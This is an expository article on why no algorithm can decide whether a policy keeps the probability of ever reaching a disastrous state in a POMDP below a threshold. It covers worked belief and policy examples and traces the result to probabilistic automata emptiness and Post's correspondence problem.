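# Why no algorithm can decide whether a policy keeps the risk of disaster below a threshold

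## What does it mean to avoid bad states when the state is hidden?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a random system whose current state it cannot see. The model comes from operations research in the 1960s. Engineers and computer scientists now use it for robot navigation, machine maintenance, aircraft collision avoidance and treating heart patients. In these problems, someone must act on incomplete information, and each action affects what is possible later.

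The agent in such a model usually aims to maximize its expected total reward, but it can instead aim to avoid disastrous states. In that case, all that matters is the probability that the agent, acting for an unlimited time, ever enters one of them. A designer would want to know whether any policy keeps this probability below a tolerable level, say 1 in 100. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every system.

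### States, actions and signals

The simpler model, in which nothing is hidden, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. When it tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise stay where it was. One standard they mention for judging such a robot is whether it reaches its goal with sufficient probability while avoiding "disastrous" states with near certainty. A state-avoidance model drops the goal, leaving a low probability of disaster as the only objective.

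In an MDP the agent sees the state before each action. In a POMDP it sees only a signal, which may reveal a lot, a little or nothing about the state. *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP by finite sets of states, actions and signals, and a probability P(q, a, s, q′) for each combination of them. This is the probability that, when the agent takes action a in state q, the system moves to state q′ and the agent receives signal s. Because the sets are finite and the probabilities are rational numbers, the whole description can be written as a finite text that a computer can read.

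A policy is a rule that uses the actions taken and signals received so far to pick the next action, possibly at random. The history matters for the robot described in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which uses unreliable sensors to find its way around a large office building. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Remembering its earlier moves and observations lets it tell some of those corridors apart.

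If the signals carry no information, a policy has nothing to react to, so it is a fixed sequence of actions or a random choice among such sequences. This is called a blind policy. The problem is undecidable even for blind policies.

The bad states are the ones that count as disasters. The objective concerns only whether the system ever enters one, so the model can treat every bad state as absorbing, meaning that no action takes the system out of it. All the bad states can then be merged into one. Bertrand and colleagues also add a special signal that appears exactly when the system enters the bad state. This doesn't change the problem, because the signal comes too late for the agent to use.

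The disaster probability of a policy is the probability that it ever enters a bad state. There is no deadline, and a disaster in the distant future counts as much as one tomorrow. A policy that runs a 1 in 1,000 risk at every step forever has a disaster probability of 1. To get below 1, a policy must either reach a situation in which it can stay safe forever or make the risk at each step shrink so fast that the sum of the risks is finite. The minimum disaster probability, written p*, is the smallest disaster probability over all policies.

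### Beliefs

An agent that cannot see the state can still work out how probable each state is. This probability distribution is its belief. Suppose that the belief is b, the agent takes action a and signal s arrives. The new belief b′ gives each state q′ the probability

b′(q′) = [ Σ_q b(q) · P(q, a, s, q′) ] / [ Σ_q Σ_r b(q) · P(q, a, s, r) ],

where q and r run over all states. The numerator is the probability of ending in q′ and receiving s. The denominator is the probability of receiving s at all, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to one step of the system.

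Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. At first the agent assigns probability 1/3 to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.1 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in cell 4, at the eastern end, although it has observed only that it was not at the goal after each move.

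The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability. In the row of cells, the belief changed twice but its support remained cells 1, 2 and 4. Because the set of states is finite, there are only finitely many supports. The support is enough to determine whether the agent can avoid disaster with certainty, because a policy that never leads to disaster from one belief also never leads to disaster from any other belief with the same support. For a risk between 0 and 1, the probabilities matter too.

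A belief sums up everything in the past that bears on the future. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic, because an agent that knows its current belief would learn nothing more about the present state by reviewing its past actions and signals. We can therefore treat the beliefs as the states of a new MDP, in which the agent always knows the current state. Bertrand and colleagues recall a classical theorem which implies that some policy in this belief MDP attains the minimum p* exactly. The policy can be chosen so that it uses no randomness and takes the same action whenever the agent has the same belief.

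### The question and what "undecidable" means

The input to the policy-existence problem for state avoidance is a POMDP and an initial belief, both with rational probabilities, together with a set of bad states and a rational threshold τ between 0 and 1. The problem is to decide whether some policy has a disaster probability below τ.

This is the strict version. The non-strict version requires a disaster probability of at most τ. Because some policy attains p*, the strict version can be satisfied exactly when p* < τ, and the non-strict version exactly when p* ≤ τ. The two answers differ only when p* = τ.

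A yes-or-no question of this kind is decidable if some algorithm halts on every input with the correct answer, and undecidable if no algorithm does. It is semi-decidable, which is a weaker property than decidable, if some algorithm halts on exactly the inputs whose answer is yes. That algorithm runs forever on the other inputs, so while it is still running, an observer can't tell whether the answer is no or the algorithm needs more time.

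The standard example is whether a given computer program ever halts. This is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and wait for it to halt, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it is not decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the example of a program that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem (the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2) and halts if it finds one. For over three centuries, mathematicians could not determine whether such a search would end. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, which implies that the program never halts.

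Undecidability is a property of a question over all its possible inputs, not of any single input. For example, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that a program searching for a counterexample would never halt, but the halting problem is still undecidable. Similarly, for any one POMDP and threshold, the correct answer is either yes or no, and someone may find it with an argument made for that case or an algorithm that works for a family of similar cases. An undecidability theorem rules out a single algorithm that always halts with the right answer for every POMDP and threshold, even if the algorithm can take as long as it needs to halt.

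If the yes cases and the no cases of a question are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because we can run the algorithms that confirm each answer side by side until one halts. So for an undecidable question, at least one of the two answers has no algorithm that confirms it whenever it is correct.

### An example that can be solved: look or choose

Suppose that the hidden state is s1 or s2, with probability 1/2 each. The agent has three actions: a, b and "look". Action a is safe for ever if the state is s1 and leads to disaster if it is s2. Action b is the reverse. Looking causes disaster with probability 0.1. Otherwise it leaves the hidden state unchanged and gives a signal that indicates the right state with probability 0.8, independently of earlier signals. The agent must always take one of these actions. If it only ever looks, disaster eventually occurs with probability 1,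 because the chance of surviving n looks is 0.9ⁿ, which tends to zero.

This set-up resembles the tiger problem, a classroom exercise in MIT's *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023). A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an agent that listens before opening one hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Listening reduces the agent's reward by one point in that exercise, whereas here gathering information risks the disaster that the agent wants to avoid.

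Choosing a or b at once gives a disaster probability of 0.5. If the agent looks once and then follows the signal, disaster comes either from the look itself or from a wrong signal after a harmless look:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

A policy that always looks twice does worse than one that looks once. If the two signals agree, the agent follows them, and they are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they disagree, which happens with probability 0.32, the agent has to guess and is wrong half the time. The total probability of a wrong choice is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, the same as after one look. The second look therefore adds danger without improving accuracy, and the probability of disaster is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.352.

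There are infinitely many other policies, including ones that look again only after certain signals. We can rule them all out by comparing beliefs. Each signal for s1 multiplies the odds in favour of s1 by four, and each signal for s2 divides them by four. If the probability of each state starts at 1/2, one signal raises the probability of the state it names to 4/5. A second signal raises it to 16/17 if the two agree, or returns it to 1/2 if they disagree.

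At 16/17 the agent should stop looking, because choosing the likelier state carries a risk of 1/17, or about 0.059, while any plan that begins with another look carries a risk of at least 0.1. It remains to decide what to do at 1/2 and at 4/5. (The belief in which s2 has probability 4/5 calls for the mirror-image action.) Since some best policy always takes the same action at the same belief, there are only three candidates. Choosing at 1/2 carries a risk of 0.5, and looking at 1/2 but choosing at 4/5 carries a risk of 0.28. Under the third policy, the agent looks at both beliefs, so it keeps looking until the signals for one state outnumber those for the other by two.

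Write v for the disaster probability of this last policy from 1/2, and w for its disaster probability from 4/5. From 4/5, a harmless look produces a second agreeing signal with probability 0.68 and a contrary one with probability 0.32. Hence

v = 0.1 + 0.9w,

w = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.68 × 1/17 + 0.32v) = 0.136 + 0.288v.

Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 0.3002, so p* = 0.28, and the best policy is to look once and trust the signal. A threshold of 0.3 can be met, but 0.25 cannot. At a threshold of exactly 0.28, the answer is no to the strict question and yes to the non-strict one.

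### Why the general case is harder

Bertrand and colleagues note that when the agent can see the state of a finite MDP, computing p* reduces to solving a linear program of modest size, which takes polynomial time. The state of the belief MDP is also visible, but there can be infinitely many such states, and the linear program would then need infinitely many unknowns.

One action is enough to produce infinitely many beliefs. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, the system may be in a harmless state q1 or in a state q2 from which disaster is still possible, and the agent receives the same signal at every step until disaster occurs. After n such signals, the probability of q2 is 2/(3ⁿ + 1), or 1/2, 1/5, 1/14, 1/41 and so on. These numbers arise, for instance, if the two states are equally likely after the first signal and each step from q2 leads with equal probability to q1, back to q2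 or to the bad state. The agent grows more confident that it is safe but is never certain. No belief occurs twice, although the support is always {q1, q2}.

The risk is easy to calculate when only one action is available. With several actions and signals, each belief can lead to several new ones, and small differences in probability may change the best action. An algorithm can examine every belief reachable within 10,000 steps and still have to account for what happens later.

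The look-or-choose example also has infinitely many reachable beliefs, since the odds can be any power of four. We could solve it by hand because every look carries a fixed risk of 0.1, which makes it pointless to look beyond 16/17 and leaves only a handful of beliefs to compare. This argument for stopping does not apply to systems where information carries no risk, or a risk that shrinks from step to step. If we could compute, from the description of any POMDP, a cut-off beyond which no further belief affected the answer, the policy-existence problem would become a finite calculation. The theorem of Madani and colleagues implies that no general method can compute such a cut-off.

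## How does avoiding disaster differ from maximising expected reward?

In most work on Markov decision processes, the agent receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to collect as much as possible. If the agent acts for an unlimited time, the rewards may add up to infinity, or their running total may never settle on a value, so "as much as possible" needs a definition, and researchers use several. Disaster avoidance is a special case of one of them, but it behaves quite differently from the objectives people usually mean by maximising reward.

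### Adding up rewards for ever

Write r1, r2, r3 and so on for the rewards at successive steps. Under the discounted criterion, the agent maximises the expected value of

r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + …,

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The sum is finite whenever the rewards are bounded, but rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing.

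The average criterion takes the expected reward per step over the first n steps and lets n grow. Anything that happens only once has no effect on this limit. For example, a single reward of 1,000 adds 1,000/n to the average, and 1,000/n tends to zero as n grows.

One can also add up the rewards as they are, but the sum may not exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. The simplest remedy is to allow rewards of one sign only. *Convergent Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1975) names two papers that did this. Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966) studied problems in which every reward is at most zero, and a 1967 paper by David Blackwell studied "positive" problems, in which every reward is at least zero. In both cases the running total can move in only one direction, so it approaches a limit, though the limit may be infinite.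 Hordijk's own "convergent" problems allow rewards of both signs, provided that the expected sum of their absolute values is finite under every policy.

### A disaster costs 1

To turn state avoidance into a negative problem, give the agent a reward of −1 when it first enters a bad state and 0 at every other step. Bad states are absorbing, so the agent pays at most once. Its total cost is 1 if disaster ever occurs and 0 if it never does. For a policy with disaster probability D, the expected total cost is therefore

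1 × D + 0 × (1 − D) = D.

The expected total reward is −D, so maximising it is the same as minimising D, and a policy has D < τ exactly when its expected total reward is above −τ. State avoidance is therefore a very restricted form of expected-reward maximisation, in which the designer chooses only which states are bad. It is also convergent in Hordijk's sense, because the absolute values of the rewards never add up to more than 1.

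Reaching a goal is encoded with the opposite sign. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it first enters a goal state and 0 otherwise, so the problem is positive and the expected total reward is the probability of ever reaching the goal.

The encoding works only without discounting. Suppose that policy A runs a 1% risk of disaster at the first step and is safe from then on, while policy B leads to certain disaster at step 1,001. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost is 0.01 for A and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, for B. The discounted criterion ranks B ahead of A because B's disaster comes late. The average criterion can't separate the two policies, since a one-time cost averages out to zero over the long run. State avoidance gives A a score of 0.01 and B a score of 1.

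### Waiting

Bertrand and colleagues describe a three-state system in which the agent can wait or act. Waiting leaves the system where it is. Acting moves it to a target state or a harmless state with equal probability, and it then stays there.

An agent that waits for ever reaches the target with probability 0, and one that acts reaches it with probability 1/2. Acting is therefore the best choice if the target is a goal, but waiting for ever is best if the target is a disaster, even though the system is the same in both cases.

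An agent can also postpone acting at random. Suppose that it acts with probability 1/2 at the first step and, if it is still waiting, with probability 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. The probability that it never acts is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289,

so it reaches the target with probability (1 − 0.289)/2, or about 0.356. If the target is a goal, this is worse than acting at once. If it is a disaster, it is better than acting at once, even though the agent is never out of danger while it waits.

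Delay helps only where waiting is safe, which it is not in the look-or-choose example, where every look carries a risk of 0.1.

### Is there always a best policy?

Now suppose that looking carries no risk, a wrong choice is still a disaster, and a right choice counts as reaching a goal. Signals are still right 80% of the time. An agent that wants to avoid disaster can look for ever, which makes its probability of disaster exactly 0.

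An agent that never chooses has no chance of reaching the goal. By looking often enough before it chooses, it can raise its chance of choosing correctly to 0.99, 0.999 or any other number below 1, but not to 1, because any finite run of signals may be misleading. The least upper bound on this chance is therefore 1, but no policy attains it, so for every policy there is a better one.

In a POMDP, which has finitely many actions, some policy always attains the minimum disaster probability p*. But policies may get arbitrarily close to the maximum probability of reaching a goal without any of them attaining it, as Bertrand and colleagues point out for MDPs with infinitely many states. When there are finitely many states and actions and the agent can see the state, some policy attains the maximum too. The difference arises in POMDPs because the agent may pass through infinitely many beliefs.

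Hordijk's analysis helps to explain it. Let v(x) be the best expected total reward from x, where x is a state that the agent can see (in a POMDP, a belief). A policy is "conserving" if no action it takes loses any of this value, meaning that the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of v afterwards equals the value of v before. If the agent starts at x0, follows a conserving policy and is at xn after n steps, adding up these equalities gives

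v(x0) = E[r1 + … + rn] + E[v(xn)],

where E stands for the expected value. As n grows, the first term on the right tends to the policy's total expected reward. The policy therefore collects v(x0) minus whatever value is still outstanding in the limit. Hordijk calls a policy "equalizing" if the outstanding value tends to zero, and shows that a policy is optimal exactly when it is both conserving and equalizing.

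In disaster avoidance, every reward is at most zero, so v is never positive and neither is the outstanding value. A conserving policy then collects at least v(x0), which makes it optimal because no policy can collect more. The agent only has to avoid actions that increase its minimum risk. With finitely many actions, at least one action that does not increase it is always available.

When the agent is trying to reach a goal, the outstanding value can stay positive forever. If looks are free, the problem has value 1 at every belief the agent can reach by looking, and looking is the only action that preserves this value. An agent that always preserves the value therefore looks forever and collects 1 − 1 = 0.

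The minimum risk may also be unattainable if the agent has infinitely many actions. In another example from Bertrand and colleagues, the agent chooses from an infinite list of actions, and the i-th action leads to disaster with probability 1/2ⁱ. The agent can make the risk arbitrarily small, but no action reduces it to zero.

### What finite horizons reveal

An algorithm can examine only finitely many steps. Let pn be the lowest probability of disaster within the first n steps, over all policies. An algorithm can calculate pn exactly, because there are finitely many histories of actions and signals of length n. As n grows, pn never falls, since a disaster within n steps is also a disaster within n + 1. It never exceeds p*, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that it tends to p* when the agent has finitely many actions.

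The best chance of reaching a goal within n steps also rises with n, towards the least upper bound of the chances of ever reaching it. Both quantities are lower bounds, so they can guarantee a good chance of reaching the goal but not a low risk of disaster. A policy that reaches the goal within n steps with probability 0.7 has at least that chance overall, whatever it does later, but a policy with an n-step risk of 0.1 may still lead to certain disaster at step n + 1.

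The original look-or-choose problem, in which looking is risky, shows the difference. The table gives the lowest risk of disaster within n steps and the highest chance of having made the right choice by then.

| Steps | Lowest risk of disaster | Best chance of a right choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.72 |
| 5 or more | 0.28 | 0.72 |

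Over one or two steps, the agent minimises the risk by looking every time, because this postpones the dangerous choice until after the horizon. Looking twice carries a risk of only 0.19, but an agent that kept looking would eventually reach disaster. Once the horizon reaches five steps, postponing the choice no longer lowers the risk, and the lowest risk equals p* = 0.28. In other systems, the lowest risk over n steps, pn, may keep rising without ever reaching p*.

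We can use the lower bounds to prove that no policy meets a threshold. After three steps, the lowest risk is 0.248, so some policy might still stay below 0.25. After four steps, it is 0.272, so no policy does. But we can't use any value of pn to prove that a threshold of 0.3 is achievable. To prove that, we need a policy whose risk is below 0.3 over all time, such as looking once and then choosing.

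Bertrand and colleagues therefore also calculate an upper bound on p*. They count a run as a failure if, after n steps, it has either led to disaster or not yet reached a situation in which the agent can stay safe for ever. The upper bound is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve, and some policy keeps the risk of disaster at or below it. In the look-or-choose problem, the bound is 0.5 after one step and 0.28 after two.

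The convergence of pn to p* also depends on having finitely many actions. Suppose the agent begins by choosing any whole number i, and disaster follows after exactly i steps. However long the horizon, the agent can choose a larger number, so the lowest n-step risk is 0 for every n. Yet disaster is certain under every policy. Bertrand and colleagues use this example to show that the limit of the finite-horizon risks can be 0 when the true minimum risk is 1.

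Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, study what to do in such cases. The usual method starts from a value of 0 at the horizon and repeatedly works out the best value one step earlier. The limit of these values is correct in positive problems but may be too high in negative ones. When it is too high, one has to keep applying the same operation, starting from the limit.

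In the countdown, the limit assigns −1 to every number that the agent might have chosen but still assigns 0 to the start. One more application corrects the start's value to −1, because every choice there is worth −1. Maitra and Sudderth prove that continuing in this way through all the countable ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity, always produces the right values. They also retell an example by Blackwell, an avoidance problem with a penalty of 1 for entering an absorbing state, in which no countable stage is enough.

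A POMDP with finitely many actions needs no such continuation, because pn tends to p* as n increases. But the terms computed so far are not enough to determine how much further the sequence will rise.

### What the objective ignores

State avoidance ranks policies by their disaster probability alone. Suppose the disaster for the office robot is falling down the stairs. One policy keeps the robot in the mail room all day, and another has it deliver mail and coffee on a route that never goes near the stairs. Both have a disaster probability of 0, so they rank equally. If the delivery policy had a disaster probability of one in a million, the mail room policy would rank higher, no matter how much mail the robot would deliver under the other.

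A general reward function lets useful work be traded against the risk of disaster. Suppose the deliveries are worth 5 in total and carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster that subtracts K from the reward. The working policy then has an expected reward of 5 − K/1,000, which is better than doing nothing if K is below 5,000. Whatever finite K the designer picks, enough useful work will justify some risk of disaster. Such trades are normal in decision-theoretic planning, which Boutilier and colleagues describe as a search for plans with high expected utility rather than plans guaranteed to achieve certain goals. State avoidance rules out these trades, so the designer doesn't have to choose K, but the objective gives the agent no reason to do anything useful.

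With a threshold τ, every policy whose disaster probability is below τ is acceptable, and the designer can choose among them by some other standard, such as the number of deliveries. But this is only possible if the answer to the policy-existence problem is yes.

### Why avoidance needs its own theorem

Madani and colleagues first proved that no algorithm can decide whether some plan reaches its goal with a probability above a given threshold. They then proved analogous results for POMDPs with discounted or undiscounted total reward, average reward and state avoidance. A later paper, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, credits them with proving undecidability for "all main rationality criteria".

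State avoidance is worth listing separately, even though the cost-1 encoding makes it a case of undiscounted total reward, because its undecidability doesn't follow from that of total reward. Total reward could have been undecidable only because of features that avoidance lacks, such as the need to balance gains against losses. The implication does hold in the other direction. An algorithm that solved every total-reward problem would also solve every avoidance problem, so if avoidance is undecidable, total reward is too.

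Swapping success and failure in the theorem about goals proves undecidability for disasters only if the agent can't gain by postponing its choice forever. If every run ends in either the goal or disaster, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a chance of success above 0.7 is the same as a chance of disaster below 0.3. But if the agent can look without penalty, it can keep looking forever and reach neither, and both probabilities are then 0.

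## Where does the undecidability come from?

Madani and colleagues derived their theorem about goals from an older result about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that read a word one letter at a time and move at random among finitely many states. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it accepts some word with probability above 1/2. The proof takes a string-matching puzzle that no algorithm can solve in general and turns each instance into an automaton that accepts some word with probability above 1/2 exactly when that instance has a solution.

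### Probabilistic finite automata

Michael Rabin introduced probabilistic finite automata in 1963. Such an automaton has a finite alphabet and a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states. Each letter has a table of probabilities for moving from any state to any other. The automaton reads a word from left to right, makes one random move per letter and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state.

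If we write the table for the letter a as a matrix M(a), with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, the probability of accepting the word a1a2…am is

π · M(a1) · M(a2) · … · M(am) · f.

Here π is a row of numbers with a 1 for the start state and zeros elsewhere, and f is a column with a 1 for each accepting state and zeros elsewhere.

For any one word, this is a routine calculation. The emptiness problem is to decide whether an automaton with rational probabilities accepts any word with probability above 1/2, or whether the set of such words is empty. An algorithm can check the words in order of length and halt when it finds one that qualifies, so the problem is semi-decidable, but if there is no such word, the search never ends. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, notes that the problem is undecidable for every fixed threshold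 strictly between 0 and 1.

Most papers credit this theorem to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 monograph contains a proof. Rote traced it to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, whom Paz credited in his bibliographical notes. In 1989, Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found an independent proof that leads to a stronger theorem. The older proof is easier to check by hand. Rote gives a short version of it, and so does *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017).

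### Post's correspondence problem

The puzzle is Post's correspondence problem, named after the logician Emil Post. We are given a list of pairs of strings and may use each pair as often as we like. We choose a sequence of pairs, join their first strings in that order, and do the same with their second strings. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of at least one pair makes the two results equal.

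With the pairs A = (1, 12) and B = (21, 1), choosing A and then B gives 1 followed by 21 on the first side and 12 followed by 1 on the second. Both sides are 121, so AB is a solution. BA is not, because it gives 211 and 112.

No algorithm can decide, for every list, whether a solution exists. The standard proof converts any computer program into a list of pairs whose only solutions spell out every step of the program's run until it halts. The second string stays one step ahead of the first, and the first can catch up only if the program halts. An algorithm for Post's problem would therefore solve the halting problem. Rote cites Turlough Neary's result that the problem is undecidable even for lists of five pairs.

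Since any alphabet can be coded with two symbols, we can assume that all the strings consist of the digits 1 and 2.

### Comparing two strings with coins

An automaton with finitely many states can't store two strings that grow without limit. But it can turn each string into a probability and compare the probabilities. Read the string d1d2…dn as the base-4 fraction

x = d1/4 + d2/16 + … + dn/4ⁿ.

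Different strings give different fractions. If two strings first differ at position k, the digits there contribute a difference of 1/4ᵏ, and later digits can cancel at most two thirds of it, because 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 2/3. If one string is the other with more digits added, its fraction is larger, because none of the added digits is zero.

The next step is to build a random device that comes up heads with probability x. It has three states: undecided, heads and tails. It starts undecided. On reading a 1, it settles on heads with probability 1/4 and on tails with probability 1/2. On reading a 2, it settles on heads with probability 1/2 and on tails with probability 1/4. In both cases it stays undecided with probability 1/4. Once settled, it never changes, and if it is still undecided at the end, the result counts as tails.

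The device reaches the k-th digit with probability 1/4ᵏ⁻¹, and it then returns heads with probability dₖ/4. It therefore returns heads at the k-th digit with probability dₖ/4ᵏ, and these probabilities sum to x. Fijalkow uses the same kind of device for binary fractions.

Each letter of the automaton is a pair of strings from the list. When the automaton reads A, the pair (1, 12), one device processes 1 and a second device processes 12. Each device processes its whole string in one step, because the probabilities for the digits combine into a single table. After a word such as AB, the first device shows heads with probability x and the second with probability y, where x is the fraction for the joined first strings and y is the fraction for the joined second strings.

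The automaton has to recognise when x = y. On reading its first letter, it picks one of three tests at random and keeps to it until the end of the word:

- With probability 1/2, it runs one device for each side and accepts if both show heads.
- With probability 1/4, it runs two devices for the first side, with separate coin tosses, and accepts unless both show heads.
- With probability 1/4, it does the same for the second side.

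The tests accept with probabilities xy, 1 − x² and 1 − y². The automaton therefore accepts the word with probability

xy/2 + (1 − x²)/4 + (1 − y²)/4 = 1/2 − (x − y)²/4.

This equals 1/2 if the two strings match and is lower if they don't. The start state is not an accepting state, so the automaton never accepts the empty word, which would otherwise count as a match. The table below gives the results for all one- and two-letter words in the example.

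| Word | First string | Second string | x | y | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 0.2500 | 0.3750 | 0.4961 |
| B | 21 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.2500 | 0.4756 |
| AA | 11 | 1212 | 0.3125 | 0.3984 | 0.4982 |
| AB | 121 | 121 | 0.3906 | 0.3906 | 0.5000 |
| BA | 211 | 112 | 0.5781 | 0.3438 | 0.4863 |
| BB | 2121 | 11 | 0.5977 | 0.3125 | 0.4797 |

Two three-state devices have nine joint states, so the three tests and the start state need 28 states in total. A longer list of pairs adds letters but no states. Rote uses two-state devices and needs only 13 states.

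If an algorithm could decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some word with probability at least 1/2, we could use it to solve the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable. So no such algorithm exists.

Fijalkow proves this, following a 2010 paper by Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj. He first builds an automaton that accepts with probability p = 1/2 + (x − y)/2, which is 1/2 when the strings match. He then builds another that accepts with probability p(1 − p). This product equals 1/4 − (x − y)²/4, so it reaches 1/4 only when the strings match.

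### From "at least 1/2" to "above 1/2"

The emptiness problem is to decide whether an automaton accepts some word with probability strictly above a threshold. The automaton above never accepts a word with probability above 1/2, so at a threshold of 1/2 the answer is always no, whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

Fijalkow's paper misses this difficulty when it argues that the question must be undecidable for "above" because it is undecidable for "at least" and for "exactly". Rote points out that this inference is invalid, and the automaton described earlier is a counterexample. For automata of this form, the "at least 1/2" and "exactly 1/2" questions are undecidable, but the "above 1/2" question is trivial.

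The theorem is still true, and Nasu and Honda already had a fix, which is to add a small bonus to every acceptance probability. The bonus must raise the probability of a match above 1/2 but leave that of a near miss at or below 1/2. Let L be the length of the longest string in the list. After m letters, each joined string has at most Lm digits, so x and y are whole multiples of 1/4ᴸᵐ. If they differ, (x − y)² is at least 1/16ᴸᵐ.

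This smallest gap shrinks as the word gets longer, so the bonus must shrink too. One extra accepting state can produce such a bonus. At each letter, the automaton stays in this state with probability 1/16ᴸ and otherwise moves permanently to a rejecting state.

The new automaton makes a random choice as it reads the first letter. With probability 1/2 it runs the old automaton, with probability 1/4 it accepts whatever follows, with probability 1/16 it takes its chances in the bonus state, and with probability 3/16 it rejects. It accepts a word of m letters with probability

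1/2 − (x − y)²/8 + (1/16) · (1/16ᴸᵐ).

If the strings match, the middle term is zero and the bonus raises the total above 1/2. If they don't match, the middle term is at least twice the bonus, so the total stays below 1/2.

In the example, L = 2. The automaton now accepts the word A with probability 1/2 − 1/512 + 1/4,096, or about 0.4983, and AB with probability 1/2 + 1/1,048,576. It accepts some word with probability above 1/2 exactly when the list of pairs has a solution, so the emptiness problem is undecidable. No word has an acceptance probability of exactly 1/2, so the same automaton works whether the condition is "above 1/2" or "at least 1/2".

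Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs a seven-state automaton for which the emptiness problem is undecidable even though the only input is the probability distribution over starting states. Volker Claus showed in 1981 that the problem is decidable for automata with two states.

### The Condon–Lipton gap theorem

The proof so far relies on tiny differences in probability. Suppose the list contains only the pair (1, 11). The second string is always twice as long as the first, so there is no solution. But before we add the bonus, the automaton accepts words of one, two and three letters with probabilities of about 0.49902, 0.49990 and 0.49999, and the probabilities for longer words are even closer to 1/2. The proof so far therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that handles only cases where the differences are larger.

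Suppose a probabilistic automaton either accepts some word with probability at least 1 − ε or accepts no word with probability above ε, where ε is a fixed error between 0 and 1/2, say 0.01. Condon and Lipton proved that, for any such ε, no algorithm can tell which is true for every such automaton.

In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, Lipton (2009) recalls that Condon asked about products formed from two matrices of probabilities. She wanted to know whether one can decide if some product has a certain entry above 2/3 or if that entry is always below 1/3. Lipton first guessed that the problem was decidable, because he had worked on similar problems that were. He changed his mind after reading a paper by Rūsiņš Freivalds about automata that can move back and forth over their input.

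The full proof is in a later manuscript by Condon and Lipton (2005), *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*. It starts from machines with two counters that each hold a whole number. At every step, the machine checks which counters are zero, adds or subtracts 1 as its rules require, and moves to a new state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that these machines can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a given two-counter machine ever halts when both counters start at zero.

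For each counter machine, Condon and Lipton build an automaton whose input is supposed to be a record of the machine's run until it halts. The record lists the state and both counters at every step, with each counter written as a block of repeated letters, so 5 becomes five letters. The automaton can easily check the format, the first and last states, and the changes of state. The counters are harder to check, because the automaton has to compare the lengths of two blocks, and the counters may outgrow any finite memory.

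*Comparing two blocks.* Suppose that one block has i letters and the next has j. I follow the version in Rote's paper, which uses four coins. The automaton tosses the first coin twice for each letter of the first block, the second coin twice for each letter of the second block, and the third and fourth coins once for each letter of either block. The probabilities that a coin always comes up heads are then

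1/4ⁱ, 1/4ʲ, 1/2ⁱ⁺ʲ and 1/2ⁱ⁺ʲ.

The verdict is "different" if at least one of the first two coins always comes up heads and neither of the last two does. It is "same" if the reverse happens. Otherwise there is no verdict, which is by far the most common outcome.

If i = j, all four probabilities are equal, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If i and j differ, the coin for the shorter block is tossed fewer times than the third and fourth coins, so it is more likely than either of them to show only heads. For example, if i = 3 and j = 15, the first coin shows only heads with probability 1/64, while the third and fourth each do so with probability 1/262,144.

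The automaton also counts i − j modulo 12, which detects every difference that is not a multiple of 12. Any other difference between i and j is at least 12, which makes "different" at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same".

Freivalds had used a simpler contest, with one coin for each block. His automaton could reread the same input, so the same block was longer every time. Condon and Lipton's automaton reads its input only once, so the input has to contain many copies of the record. The first block could be too long in one copy and the second too long in the next. This doesn't affect the four-coin contest, because an error in either direction favours "different".

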